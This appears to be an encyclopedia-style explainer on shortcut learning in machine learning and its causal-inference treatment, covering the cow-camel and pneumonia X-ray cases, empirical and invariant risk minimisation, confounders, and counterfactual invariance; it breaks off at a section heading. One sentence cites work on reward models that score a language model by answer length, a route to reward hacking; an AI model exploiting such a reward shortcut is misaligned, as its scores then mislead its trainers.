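# Shortcut learning and causal inference: confounders, invariant risk minimisation and learned features

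## Shortcuts, causal graphs and environments

Shortcut learning occurs when a machine-learning model predicts a label from a feature that works in the training data but that its designers did not intend it to use, and that may fail elsewhere. Examples of such *shortcut features* are the grass behind a cow and the marks that one hospital leaves on its X-rays. Models are usually tested on held-out data from the same source as the training data, which does not expose the problem because the shortcut works there too. Causal inference, the part of statistics that deals with what would happen if someone changed something, explains that the shortcut reflects a non-causal link. It also offers a remedy, which is to make models rely on relations that stay fixed when circumstances change.

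### Cows, camels and chest X-rays

*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration of shortcut learning, a thought experiment in which someone trains a neural network to tell photographs of cows from photographs of camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert. The network reaches a low training error but fails on easy pictures of cows on a beach, because it classifies green landscapes as cows and beige ones as camels.

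The story is based on a real but smaller observation. In *Recognition in Terra Incognita*, Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) showed a commercial image tagger three photographs of cows, and none of camels. The tagger returned "cow" with a confidence of 0.99 for the one in a pasture, but "cow" was not among its top five labels for either of the two taken by the sea. Their more systematic main study used 57,868 images from 20 camera traps (fixed cameras that fire when an animal passes) in the American Southwest. A classifier trained at ten of the locations misclassified 19% of new images from those locations and 41% of images from locations it had not seen, although the mix of species was similar. Cropping the pictures to the animal reduced the error rates to 8% and 20%. The error rate was still more than twice as high at new locations, so the scenery around the animal is probably not the whole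 explanation. Researchers still use these images, and *WildIng* (2026), a model for recognising wildlife across regions, is tested on them and on photographs from the Serengeti.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained networks on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital and the Clinical Center of the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). The images labelled "pneumonia" made up 34.2% of the Mount Sinai set and 1.2% of the NIH set. They scored models by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A model trained on both hospitals scored 0.931 on new images from the same two and 0.815 on images from a hospital network in Indiana. Much of the higher score came from telling the hospitals apart. A rule that ignored the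 image and ranked patients by hospital alone scored 0.861, while the trained model scored only 0.805 on Mount Sinai images alone and 0.733 on NIH images alone.

Zech and colleagues then varied the strength of the shortcut. They drew training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and held the overall rate of pneumonia at 5%. When both hospitals had that rate, the model scored 0.739 on new data from the two hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rates were 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it scored 0.899 on the two hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The training sets were designed to differ only in the gap in prevalence, so this is good evidence that the gap led the network to use the shortcut.

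Zech and colleagues trained a separate network to identify the hospital each image came from, and it was right on more than 99.9% of the images from either site. Heat maps showed it responding to a metal token that technicians place at the edge of the frame. Later accounts have focused on this token, and Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Multiple Dimensions of Spuriousness in Machine Learning*, are among those who describe the pneumonia model itself as detecting it. However, the evidence for the token comes from the network trained to identify hospitals. Even that network did not need the token, because in a sample of NIH images most regions of the picture were enough on their own to identify the hospital, so cropping out the token would not have removed the shortcut.

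### The 2020 synthesis

Researchers had encountered versions of this problem for decades under other names, including dataset bias, covariate shift and the "Clever Hans" effect, named after a horse that seemed to understand questions but was reading the questioners' faces. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) argued that these were one phenomenon, and its vocabulary is now common. The paper sorts the rules that a model might learn into nested sets. Some rules work on the training data. Only some of these also work on a test set from the same distribution, called an i.i.d. (independent and identically distributed) test. Fewer still work on an out-of-distribution test, where the data differ systematically from the training data. A shortcut is a rule that passes the i.i.d. test but fails the out-of-distribution test.

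In a toy example from Geirhos and colleagues, a small network classifies pictures of stars and moons. In training, stars appear only at the top right or bottom left, and moons only at the top left or bottom right. At least three rules then solve the task: classify by shape, by the number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by position. The network learned to use position. It did very well on new pictures with the same layout, but no better than chance on pictures that broke the link between position and class. No i.i.d. test could have distinguished the three rules, which is why Geirhos and colleagues called for out-of-distribution tests as standard practice. They also conceded that the "intended" rule depends on the observer, since nothing in the images makes shape the right answer.

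Four years later, the survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) found that researchers still used the terms in its title loosely for a single problem. It distinguishes unwanted correlations that exist in the world, such as waterbirds spending more time near water, from those that arise from sampling, such as a photographer's signature that appears only on the waterbird pictures.

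### What average error leaves open

The *risk* of a predictor $f$ is its expected loss on inputs $X$ with labels $Y$, where the loss $\ell$ measures how bad a prediction is:

$$R(f) = \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big]$$

Nobody can compute this expectation exactly, so ordinary training replaces it with the average over the $n$ training examples and looks for the predictor that makes the average smallest:

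$$\min_f \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell(f(x_i), y_i)$$

This is *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). Vapnik's *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory* treats it as one of two basic principles for estimating a function from data.

The ERM formula depends only on predictions and labels, not on how the predictions were made. Two rules that give the same answers on the training set therefore have the same average loss, even if one uses the animal and the other uses the grass. In the stars-and-moons task, ERM does not favour shape or position, and which one the network learns depends on other factors, such as its architecture and how it is trained.

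ERM can also select a rule that uses only the shortcut. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine photographs from two countries, with 80% of cows in pasture in one and 90% in the other. Suppose that camels appear in deserts at the same rates, that the two animals are equally common, and that the countries contribute equally many pictures. A rule that uses only the background then errs on 15% of the pooled images. Suppose also that some animals are far away or half hidden, so that a rule based on shape errs on 18% of images everywhere. ERM then selects the background rule. Letting the model use both cues does not change this if the cues err independently, because the rule with the fewest errors still follows the background whenever the two disagree. More data of the same kind would not change it either.

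The link between cow and grass was 80% in one country and 90% in the other, while the link between cow and shape was the same in both. Shuffling the two collections together also removes this difference, the only clue that could have helped to tell the two features apart. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers habitually shuffle their data. The makers of MNIST, a well-known set of handwritten digits, deliberately mixed writers from different sources so that the training and test sets would match.

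### Causal graphs and interventions

A *causal graph* is a diagram of variables in which an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell (2016) illustrate this with ice cream and crime in *The Effects of Interventions*, a chapter of their primer on causal inference. Ice cream sales and violent crime rates rise together because hot weather raises both. The graph has arrows from temperature to sales and from temperature to crime, but none between sales and crime. Temperature is a *confounder*, a common cause of two variables, which makes them correlate even if neither affects the other.

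An *intervention* sets a variable from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. In the graph, this deletes every arrow that points into the variable. If a government closes all the ice cream shops, the arrow from temperature to sales disappears, and sales no longer carry any information about crime. If $S$ is a feature and $Y$ is the outcome or label, then $P(Y \mid S=s)$ is the distribution of $Y$ among the cases in which $S$ happens to equal $s$, and $P(Y \mid do(S=s))$ is the distribution that would hold if someone set $S$ to $s$ in every case. These distributions can differ, because a photograph with grass in it probably shows a cow, but painting grass behind a camel does not turn the camel into a cow.

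Data alone do not determine the second quantity. Pearl (2009), in *Causal inference in statistics*, stresses that we cannot learn from the joint distribution of symptoms and diseases whether curing the symptom would cure the disease. We also need an assumption about which relations would stay the same after the intervention. For the same reason, a statistical test on observational data cannot by itself establish that a variable is a confounder.

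Given a graph, the calculation is often simple. Let $C$ be an observed common cause of $S$ and $Y$, and suppose there are no others. Setting $S$ from outside leaves two things as they were: how common each value of $C$ is, and how $Y$ responds to $S$ and $C$ together. It also makes $S$ independent of $C$. From these facts follows the *adjustment formula*:

$$P(Y=y \mid do(S=s)) = \sum_c P(Y=y \mid S=s, C=c)\,P(C=c)$$

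The adjustment formula takes the probability of $Y=y$ given $S=s$ within each group defined by $C$, then averages these probabilities, weighting each group by its share of the whole population. The ordinary conditional probability $P(Y=y \mid S=s)$ averages the same within-group probabilities but weights each group by its share of the cases with $S=s$, and this difference in weights is the confounding.

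Adjusting for a confounder can reverse a conclusion. Pearl, Glymour and Jewell work through a drug study with 357 men and 343 women. Among men, 93% recovered with the drug and 87% without it; among women, 73% and 69%. Overall, however, about 78% of those who took the drug recovered, compared with 83% of those who did not, because most of the takers were women, who recovered less often either way. Weighting the rates for men and women by each sex's share of all 700 patients gives 83.2% with the drug and 78.2% without. Adjustment can also introduce error. If the drug works partly by lowering blood pressure, adjusting for blood pressure measured after treatment removes part of the effect under study. The adjustment variables must block the non-causal paths between $S$ and $Y$ and must not be effects of $S$.

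The pneumonia data fit the common-cause pattern fairly well. The hospital determines the marks on the image. It is also correlated with the label, partly because Mount Sinai's X-rays came mostly from inpatients too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and partly because its labels counted possible pneumonia as pneumonia. If a mark appeared on every Mount Sinai image and no others, 34.2% of the images with the mark would carry the pneumonia label. If a technician instead put the mark on every patient's image at both hospitals, the share would be about 10%, the same as in the combined data now, because no arrow runs from the mark to the disease. This conclusion relies on the graph, since the adjustment formula needs images with the mark from both hospitals. A common cause is only one of several causal structures that can produce a shortcut.

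### Environments and worst-case risk

A classifier only observes the background of a photograph and never sets it, so $P(Y \mid S)$ is the right quantity for prediction as long as circumstances stay the same. The risk with a shortcut is that $P(Y \mid S)$ may not hold elsewhere. Researchers make "elsewhere" precise with the notion of an *environment*, a setting such as a hospital, a country or a year in which data come from one distribution. Mount Sinai and the NIH are two environments, and so are any two camera traps. Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2015), in *Causal inference using invariant prediction*, treat the differences between environments as the result of interventions that nobody needs to have planned or identified.

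Each environment $e$ has its own risk $R^e(f)$, the expected loss on data from $e$. Arjovsky and colleagues judge a predictor by the worst of them:

$$R^{\mathrm{OOD}}(f) = \max_{e \in \mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}} R^e(f)$$

The superscript stands for "out of distribution". The set $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contains the training environments and every other one that could arise, including hypothetical ones; Arjovsky and colleagues mention switching off the Sun. If the cow example also includes a place where only 10% of cows stand in pasture and only 10% of camels in desert, the background rule errs on 90% of images there, while the shape rule errs on 18%, as it does everywhere. The shape rule therefore has the lower worst-case risk, although the background rule had the lower average error. No one can measure worst-case risk, because nobody has sampled most of the environments in $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$.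 Some theory has to connect the few environments in the training data with the rest.

### The causal hypothesis of transfer

Causal inference supplies a candidate. Peters and colleagues start from the direct causes of the label, its "parents" in the graph, written $\mathrm{Pa}(Y)$. If someone intervenes on any variables other than $Y$ itself, the distribution of $Y$ given its direct causes does not change. For any two environments $e$ and $e'$ that arise in this way,

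$$P^{e}(Y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y)) = P^{e'}(Y \mid \mathrm{Pa}(Y))$$

for every value of the direct causes that occurs in both. The argument is short. The graph assigns each variable a mechanism that produces it from its direct causes and some random noise. An intervention replaces the mechanisms of the variables it touches. The mechanism of $Y$ is not among them, so $Y$ still responds to its direct causes as before, however oddly those causes now behave.

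The direct causes of the label $Y$ form a *stable feature*, meaning that their relation to $Y$ is the same in all the environments considered. Other predictors are not guaranteed to be stable. An indirect cause affects $Y$ through an intermediate variable, and an intervention on that variable can break the connection. Leaving out a direct cause can also make the feature unstable, because the omitted cause may be correlated with the included ones in one environment but not another.

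Arjovsky and colleagues extend the argument from stability to performance. They let $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ contain every intervention that keeps the graph free of cycles, preserves the average value of $Y$ given its direct causes, and keeps the noise in $Y$ within bounds. Over that set, they state, a predictor has the lowest possible worst-case risk if and only if it uses only the direct causes of $Y$. Intuitively, if a linear model gives some weight to a variable that does not cause $Y$, an intervention can set that variable to a million and so push the prediction to an extreme value.

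The hypothesis is that a predictor built on the direct causes of the label should transfer to new environments, and that one built on spurious correlations should not. This depends on conditions that real data may not meet. Interventions must not act on the label's own mechanism, as happens when a hospital changes its criteria for recording pneumonia. In the basic version, no unobserved variable can influence both the label and its direct causes. The optimality result also depends on how wide $\mathcal{E}_{\mathrm{all}}$ is. If the environments a model will meet differ only mildly from the training data, a predictor that makes some use of the background can have lower error than the causal predictor in every one of them.

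Peters and colleagues also assume that the variables of the graph are given, as columns in a table. But a photograph consists of pixels, and Arjovsky and colleagues doubt that pixels cause one another or anything else. In their view, the causal relations hold between the real-world things that the camera recorded. They proposed invariant risk minimisation to recover stable features from the pixels without first specifying the graph.

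## Whether a shortcut feature is a confounder

A shortcut feature is usually not a confounder. In the causal graph that researchers most often draw for shortcut learning, the confounder is a common cause of the shortcut feature and the label. In the pneumonia data, the hospital is the confounder, and the marks it leaves on the image are the shortcut feature. Other shortcuts involve no confounder. Some researchers call the shortcut feature a confounder anyway. This is often loose wording, but the term has an exact meaning when the outcome under study is the model's prediction rather than the label.

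### One correlation, four causal graphs

Let $S$ be a binary shortcut feature and $Y$ a binary label. Each equals 1 in half of all cases, and they agree in 82% of cases, so $P(Y=1 \mid S=1) = 0.82$. At least four causal graphs can produce these data.

In the *common-cause* graph, $S \leftarrow C \rightarrow Y$, a third variable $C$ is a fair coin, and $S$ and $Y$ each copy it with probability 0.9, independently of each other. They agree if both copy $C$ or both fail to, which has probability $0.9^2 + 0.1^2 = 0.82$. If someone sets $S$ to 1 in every case, $C$ remains a fair coin and $Y$ goes on copying it. The adjustment formula gives

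$$P(Y=1 \mid do(S=1)) = 0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.5 = 0.5$$

In the *anti-causal* graph, $Y \rightarrow S$, the shortcut feature is an effect of the label. Suppose $Y$ is a fair coin and $S$ copies it with probability 0.82. Setting $S$ from outside deletes the only arrow, so it doesn't affect $Y$, and $P(Y=1 \mid do(S=1))$ is again 0.5.

In the *selection* graph, $S$ and $Y$ are independent fair coins, but both affect whether a case enters the dataset. Suppose that a collector keeps every matching pair and keeps each mismatched pair with probability 18/82, or about 22%. Out of 164 pairs, 82 match on average and 82 do not. The collector keeps all the matches and 18 of the mismatches, so 82 of the 100 pairs in the dataset agree. In the unselected population, setting $S$ to 1 leaves the probability of $Y=1$ at 0.5. (A researcher who set $S$ before the selection and then looked only at the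 kept pairs would still find $Y=1$ in 82% of them, because the collector would again have thrown out most of the mismatches.)

In the *direct-cause* graph, $S \rightarrow Y$, the label copies the feature with probability 0.82. Setting $S$ to 1 now affects $Y$, and $P(Y=1 \mid do(S=1))$ is 0.82, the same as the observed $P(Y=1 \mid S=1)$.

All four graphs imply the same joint distribution. $S$ and $Y$ are both 1 in 41% of cases and both 0 in another 41%, and each kind of mismatch makes up 9%. Examples of $S$ and $Y$ from one such dataset therefore can't show which graph is right, however many there are.

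Conditioning on $C$ removes the correlation in the common-cause graph. Among cases with $C=1$, the label is 1 with probability 0.9 whether $S$ is 0 or 1. The other three graphs contain no common cause to condition on, and conditioning on a variable that directly affects only the label does not remove the correlation. For example, suppose that $Y$ copies a variable $C$ with probability 0.9 in the anti-causal graph. Among cases with $C=1$, the label is then 1 in about 98% of those with $S=1$ and 66% of those with $S=0$.

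*FADO* (2026), which presents a method for explaining predictions causally, reports a test of this difference on 50 random versions of each of several small graphs. In each graph the researchers looked at one feature that predicted the outcome. When the feature and the outcome shared an observed common cause, ordinary multivariate regression and SHAP, a popular technique that divides a prediction among the input features, both correctly gave the feature an effect near zero. Both failed when the feature was downstream of the outcome. Controlling for every observed confounder therefore does not always protect against shortcuts.

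### When conditions change

The four graphs imply different predictions about new environments. For each graph, the table gives one change in conditions and the resulting value of $P(Y=1 \mid S=1)$.

| Causal graph | $P(Y=1 \mid S=1)$ in training | $P(Y=1 \mid do(S=1))$ | Change in conditions | $P(Y=1 \mid S=1)$ afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common cause | 0.82 | 0.5 | $C=1$ falls from 50% to 10% of cases | 0.5 |
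| Anti-causal | 0.82 | 0.5 | $Y=1$ falls from 50% to 10% of cases | 0.34 |
| Selection | 0.82 | 0.5 (unselected population) | The collector keeps every pair | 0.5 |
| Direct cause | 0.82 | 0.82 | $S=1$ falls from 50% to 10% of cases | 0.82 |

In the common-cause row, $S$ and $Y$ still copy $C$ as before, and only the frequency of $C$ has changed. Researchers call this a hidden confounding shift when $C$ is unobserved. The link can also break if $C$ stops affecting $S$, for instance if a hospital stops putting metal tokens on its X-rays.

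The anti-causal feature $S$ loses predictive value when the label $Y$ becomes rare, although $S$ still copies $Y$ with probability 0.82. Similarly, a medical test can give mostly false alarms when the disease is rare. Anyone who knows the new base rate can correct for this, but a change in how the label produces the feature is harder to correct for.

A feature can be an effect of the label without being a shortcut. Blaas, Goliński and colleagues (2024), in *Considerations for Distribution Shift Robustness of Diagnostic Models in Healthcare*, point out that diagnosis normally means predicting a cause from its effects. For example, heart disease affects the electrocardiogram (ECG), and the designers want the model to use the ECG to predict the disease.

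A correlation due to selection lasts as long as the selection rule does. Selection can also hide a correlation. *Retrieving the Baby* (2026), a paper on selection bias in philosophy and physics, notes that choosing only cases with one value of a common cause removes the correlation that cause produces. For example, a model trained only on data from Mount Sinai could not learn to tell hospitals apart, and a researcher who studied only that data would not learn that the marks had been a problem.

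The direct-cause graph does not fit one causal definition of a shortcut. *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) reports a definition in which a feature is a shortcut if its correlation with the label is non-causal and therefore unreliable once the process behind the data changes. But Blaas and colleagues use "shortcut variable" for body mass index, which affects the ECG and can also directly contribute to left ventricular hypertrophy, an enlargement of the heart's main pumping chamber. If obesity becomes more common, the relation between the ECG alone and the disease changes, but the relation between the two measurements together and the disease stays the same, so a model should receive body mass index as an input.

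Blaas and colleagues simulated this with a binary covariate that equalled 1 for 40% of the training patients. A predictor that used only the biomarker did worse than random guessing once that share rose above 80%, while one that also used the covariate remained optimal. This was an extreme case, in which a high biomarker reading suggested disease in one group and health in the other. In milder settings, the two predictors did almost equally well. When the covariate and the disease were correlated only through a common cause, including the covariate could make the predictor less robust than ignoring it, so the right training constraint depends on the causal graph.

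Language has similar cases. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish features that are irrelevant to the label, such as the punctuation in a film review, from features whose effect depends on context, such as the word "not". Researchers often call both spurious, but a model should ignore only the irrelevant ones, because it could not understand the review if it ignored negation.

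Ordinary training picks up shortcuts whether or not a confounder is behind them. Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, built three kinds of shortcut into text datasets. For the anti-causal kind, they inserted a token that usually agreed with the label. For confounding, they let a hidden coin flip influence both the label and the inserted token. For selection, they inserted nothing but kept mostly the texts in which an existing feature happened to match the label. In one task, predicting whether readers would find a book review helpful, a classifier trained by ERM scored 81%, 87% and 84% under the three mechanisms on new data like the training data. When the link between shortcut and label was reversed, it scored 12%, 50% and 54%, where guessing would give 50%. A shortcut without a confounder can therefore be at least as damaging as one with a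 confounder, although the shortcuts differed in strength, so these figures do not show that anti-causal shortcuts are worse in general.

Data from several environments can help to identify the graph. If only the base rates have changed, $P(S \mid Y)$ stays fixed in the anti-causal graph and $P(Y \mid S)$ stays fixed in the direct-cause graph. *Identifying Structural Biases from Causal Mechanism Shifts* (Nanavati, Vreeken and Kaltenpoth, 2026) uses a similar asymmetry to tell hidden confounding from selection. Suppose $W$ affects $X$. If a hidden common cause of $X$ and some other variable shifts, the distribution of $X$ given $W$ changes but the distribution of $W$ does not. If the data contain only cases that pass a threshold on some effect of $X$, and the threshold moves, both distributions change, because a rule that favours high values of $X$ also favours the values of $W$ that lead to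 them. A shift in selection therefore changes the distribution of every upstream variable given its causes, whereas a shift in confounding changes it only for the direct effects of the hidden variable. The method needs a causal graph of the observed variables, which can be estimated, and assumes that changes in different mechanisms are infrequent and independent.

### Waterbirds and the chain from A to C

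The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* defines each of the three terms in its title. A model's designers decide which input features are relevant to the task, and a correlation between the label and any other feature is spurious, however strong. A shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on a spurious correlation, and a confounder is one possible source of such a correlation.

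By this definition, whether a correlation is spurious depends on the task. Someone who wanted to classify birds by habitat would count the background as relevant and the bird's features as spurious. As *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024) explains, statisticians instead call a correlation spurious if it is non-causal, whether it comes from chance or a third variable, and some such correlations are stable enough to be useful.

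The survey distinguishes *sampling-induced* correlations from *world-induced* ones and traces all the sampling-induced ones to selection bias, broadly defined to include careless web scraping, measurement errors and deliberate data poisoning. This distinction helps in deciding whether better data collection could remove the problem, but it does not correspond to the four graphs. For example, the survey describes a signature that appears only on waterbird pictures. This might happen because one photographer signs every picture and photographs only waterbirds. The photographer would then be a common cause of the signature and the label, even though the correlation is sampling-induced.

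The survey's main example is a classifier that should tell waterbirds from landbirds but relies on whether there is water in the background. In the survey's causal graph, a bird's appearance and abilities determine both where it lives and whether it counts as a waterbird. These characteristics are therefore the confounder, and the background is the shortcut feature. The designers want the model to use this confounder, whereas in the pneumonia data the confounder was the hospital, which they wanted the model to ignore. Removing the confounder might help the pneumonia model, but it would take away the information the bird classifier needs.

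The survey's graph describes birds in the wild, but the standard Waterbirds benchmark has a different graph. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa and Hashimoto, 2019) introduced the benchmark. According to *Just Train Twice* (2021), its makers pasted birds cut from one set of photographs onto backgrounds from another, so that 95% of waterbirds in the training data appear on water and 95% of landbirds on land. Because they chose the backgrounds based on the label, the background is an anti-causal feature. Any two birds with the same label have the same chance of a water background, whereas in nature a puffin is more likely than a mallard to be at sea, although both are waterbirds. The test set splits each class evenly between land and water, as if someone had intervened and chosen each background by tossing a coin.

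The survey uses a simple chain, $A \rightarrow B \rightarrow C$, to argue that removing confounding would not remove all shortcuts. No variable in the chain is a common cause of the other two, yet all three correlate. A model can predict $B$ from its effect $C$, which works until someone intervenes on $C$. It can also predict $C$ from its indirect cause $A$. The survey says that this fails if someone intervenes on $C$, but such an intervention would make even the direct cause $B$ useless for predicting $C$. An intervention on $B$ is a better example, because it breaks the link between $A$ and $C$ but leaves the link between $B$ and $C$ intact.

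### The shortcut as a confounder of the prediction

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* recommends keeping "confounder" for its causal meaning, but researchers still use the word more loosely. For example, *Overcoming Shortcut Learning in Graph Neural Networks through Active Explanation Guidance* (Younesian, Azzolin and colleagues, 2026) describes shortcuts as "also called *confounders*". In one of its datasets, training examples of one class have an added purple node and those of the other have an added cyan node. The label determines the colour, so in causal terms the coloured node is an effect of the label, not a confounder. This terminology does not affect the method, which does not rely on causal adjustment. An expert marks the parts of the input that the network should not use, and training then penalises the network's sensitivity to them.

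Other researchers mean the word literally. Whether they are right depends on which cause and effect they have in mind, because a variable is a confounder only relative to a particular pair. VanderWeele and Shpitser (2013), in *On the definition of a confounder*, compared six possible definitions, looking for one under which adjusting for all confounders removes all confounding and each confounder helps remove it in at least some context. The traditional definition, a variable associated with both the exposure (the supposed cause) and the outcome, fails the second requirement because adjusting for some such variables creates bias where there was none. Only one definition met both requirements. Under it, a variable is a confounder if it comes before the exposure and belongs to at least one set of variables that is enough to remove confounding but would not be if any member were left out.

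In the common-cause graph, $C$ meets this definition for the effect of $S$ on $Y$. $S$ is the exposure, so it cannot confound that effect, but it may confound the effect of another variable. For example, body mass index confounds the relation between heart disease and the ECG because it affects both.

Sui, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Attention for Interpretable and Generalizable Graph Classification*, call the shortcut feature a confounder in this relative sense. They classify inputs that are themselves graphs, such as molecules, whose atoms are nodes and whose bonds are edges. One task is to predict whether a molecule is mutagenic. The intended feature $F$ is a functional group such as nitrogen dioxide, and the shortcut feature $S$ is a carbon ring that often occurs alongside it. Both are parts of the molecule $G$. The network combines them into a representation $R$, from which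 it computes a prediction $\hat{Y}$. Besides the causal path $F \rightarrow R \rightarrow \hat{Y}$, this graph contains the path

$$F \leftarrow G \rightarrow S \rightarrow R \rightarrow \hat{Y}$$

This is a *backdoor path*, a path from cause to outcome that begins with an arrow into the cause. It can make $F$ correlate with the prediction even if the network does not use $F$. The common cause is $G$, but holding $S$ fixed also blocks the path, and under VanderWeele and Shpitser's definition, two variables on one path can both be confounders if adjusting for either is enough. So in this graph, the shortcut feature is a confounder of the effect of the intended feature on the model's output.

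Adjustment gives

$$P(\hat{Y} \mid do(F)) = \sum_s P(\hat{Y} \mid F, S=s)\,P(S=s)$$

Suppose half of all molecules contain the functional group, and carbon rings occur in 90% of those with the group and 10% of those without it. A network that detects only rings will classify as mutagenic 90% of the molecules with the group and 10% of those without it, so its output appears to depend on the group. Rings occur in half of all molecules, so after adjusting for rings, the probability of a mutagenic classification is 0.5 with or without the group, which shows that the group has no effect on the output.

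Similar reasoning appears in other fields. *Disentangling Bias by Modeling Intra- and Inter-modal Causal Attention* (2025), on sentiment analysis, describes backdoor adjustment for a "confounding shortcut feature". *CouCE* (2026), on measuring image similarity, treats the background as a confounder because it affects both the image and the spurious features that a network extracts from it.

### What the adjustment assumes

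Sui and colleagues use the formula to train a network. The main difficulty is that nobody has labelled the parts of each molecule as $F$ or $S$, so their method, causal attention learning, estimates the division. It computes two scores that add up to one for every node and edge, and uses them to split the input into a "causal" part and a "trivial" part. One term of the training loss rewards correct predictions from the causal part. Another pushes predictions from the trivial part towards equal probabilities for all classes. A third term adds the network's representation of one input's causal part to its representation of a randomly chosen input's trivial part, and rewards the network for still predicting the first input's label. If the split is right, the trivial part carries no information about the label in these recombined examples, so relying on it does not improve the predictions.

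Sui and colleagues tested this on 8,000 artificial graphs, each made by attaching a small pattern, such as a house or a cycle, to a larger base. The pattern determined the class. In one training set, 90% of the houses but only 10% of the other patterns had a tree as their base; the test set had no such bias. The method raised the accuracy of one standard network, GIN, from 89.6% to 95.3%. When the training set was unbiased, accuracy rose only from 96.7% to 96.9%, which suggests that the larger gain came from reducing the use of the shortcut. For another network, GCN, the gains were 7.3 points with the bias and 4.2 without it, so much of that improvement probably had another source. On six real biological and social datasets, the gains were below 1.5 points, mostly within the variation between test splits.

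The estimated split can also be wrong. Chen, Bian and colleagues (2023), in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, analysed two related methods, DIR and GREA, which also recombine estimated parts of different inputs. In their example, the stable part of an input disagrees with the label in 25% of cases and the shortcut part in only 15%. A method that favours the more predictive part may therefore mistake the shortcut part for the stable one. If it does, it keeps the shortcut part together with its label and attaches stable parts at random. In the new examples, the shortcut part still disagrees with the label in 15% of cases, but the stable part disagrees in 50%. The stable part is now useless as a predictor, and the shortcut's advantage over it has grown. Sui and colleagues recombine internal representations instead of inputs, but their method also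 depends on a correct split.

Even with a correct split, the method assumes that carbon rings do not contribute to mutagenicity. Sui and colleagues' graph contains the prediction but not the true label, so it does not explain why the rings and mutagenicity correlate in the data. The reason could be a common cause, selection or a real chemical effect of the rings. If the rings did contribute to mutagenicity, some of the recombined examples would have the wrong label, and training on them would teach the network to ignore a cause.

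## How the causal graph decides which independence to impose in training

If the training data records an attribute that a model should ignore, designers can penalise the model when its predictions depend on that attribute. They can require the predictions to be independent of the attribute across the whole dataset or among examples with the same label. These two conditions usually conflict, and the causal graph determines which one fits the data. Imposing the wrong one can reduce accuracy and even make the model more sensitive to the attribute.

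### Counterfactual invariance

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a common way of testing models, which is to change something irrelevant in the input and see whether the prediction changes. For example, someone might replace "Adam Sandler", a comedy actor, with "Hugh Grant", a romance actor, in a film review and check that the predicted star rating stays the same. Let $Z$ be the attribute that should not matter, here the genre, and let $X(z)$ be the input that would have occurred if $Z$ had been $z$ and all else had been equal. A predictor $f$ is *counterfactually invariant* to $Z$ if

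$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'$$

except in cases with probability zero. In words, the prediction for each individual input would have been the same whatever value $Z$ had taken. $Z$ need not be part of the input. It leaves traces there, such as the names of comedy actors, and these traces are the shortcut feature. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the same definition to reward models, which score the answers of a language model during its training, with the length of the answer as $Z$.

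Nobody observes the same review in two genres, so we cannot confirm from ordinary data that a predictor is counterfactually invariant. Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences of invariance that we can test with ordinary data. They write $X_Z^{\perp}$ for the part of the input that $Z$ does not affect, and prove that, under mild conditions, a predictor is counterfactually invariant exactly when it depends only on this part. If $f$ is counterfactually invariant, any independence between $X_Z^{\perp}$ and $Z$ must therefore also hold between $f(X)$ and $Z$, and we can read from the causal graph which independence to expect.

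### Which condition follows from which graph

The table gives the condition a counterfactually invariant predictor must satisfy in each case of the theorem. The symbol $\perp$ means "is independent of", and the vertical bar means "given".

| Causal direction | What links $Y$ and $Z$ | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| The label causes the features | Confounding or selection | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |
| The features cause the label | Confounding, no selection | $f(X) \perp Z$ |
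| The features cause the label | Selection, no confounding, and the association is purely spurious | $f(X) \perp Z \mid Y$ |

"Purely spurious" means that once $Z$ and $X_Z^{\perp}$ are known, the rest of the input adds no information about the label. The theorem gives no condition for the case where the features cause the label and both confounding and selection are present.

Film ratings illustrate the anti-causal case, because a reviewer's rating shapes the text. If romantic comedies get higher ratings than horror films, their reviews will use warmer wording, but only because of the ratings. Among reviews with the same rating, the warmth of the wording is independent of the genre.

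When readers vote on whether a product review is helpful, the features cause the label, since readers vote after reading the review. Let $Z$ be whether the review is positive. Suppose that half of all reviews are detailed and, independently of that, half are about books. Book reviews are all positive, other reviews are all negative, and readers find a review helpful if it is detailed or about a book. The type of product is then a confounder of sentiment and helpfulness. A predictor that uses only the level of detail is counterfactually invariant, and its output is independent of sentiment in the whole dataset. Among the helpful reviews, however, every negative one is detailed, while only half of the positive ones are. This is because helpfulness is a common effect of detail and product type, and conditioning on a common effect generally makes its causes correlate. Penalising dependence between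 the output and sentiment given the label would therefore increase the training loss of a good predictor.

Selection changes this because, if the chance of entering the dataset depends on $Y$ and $Z$, the dataset is already conditioned on a common effect of the two. $X_Z^{\perp}$ then correlates with $Z$ through the label. Holding the label fixed removes this correlation, but only if the association between $Y$ and $Z$ is purely spurious. If $Z$ also influenced the label through the text, the label would be a common effect of $Z$ and $X_Z^{\perp}$, and holding it fixed would create a new correlation.

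### The penalty, and what happens if it is the wrong one

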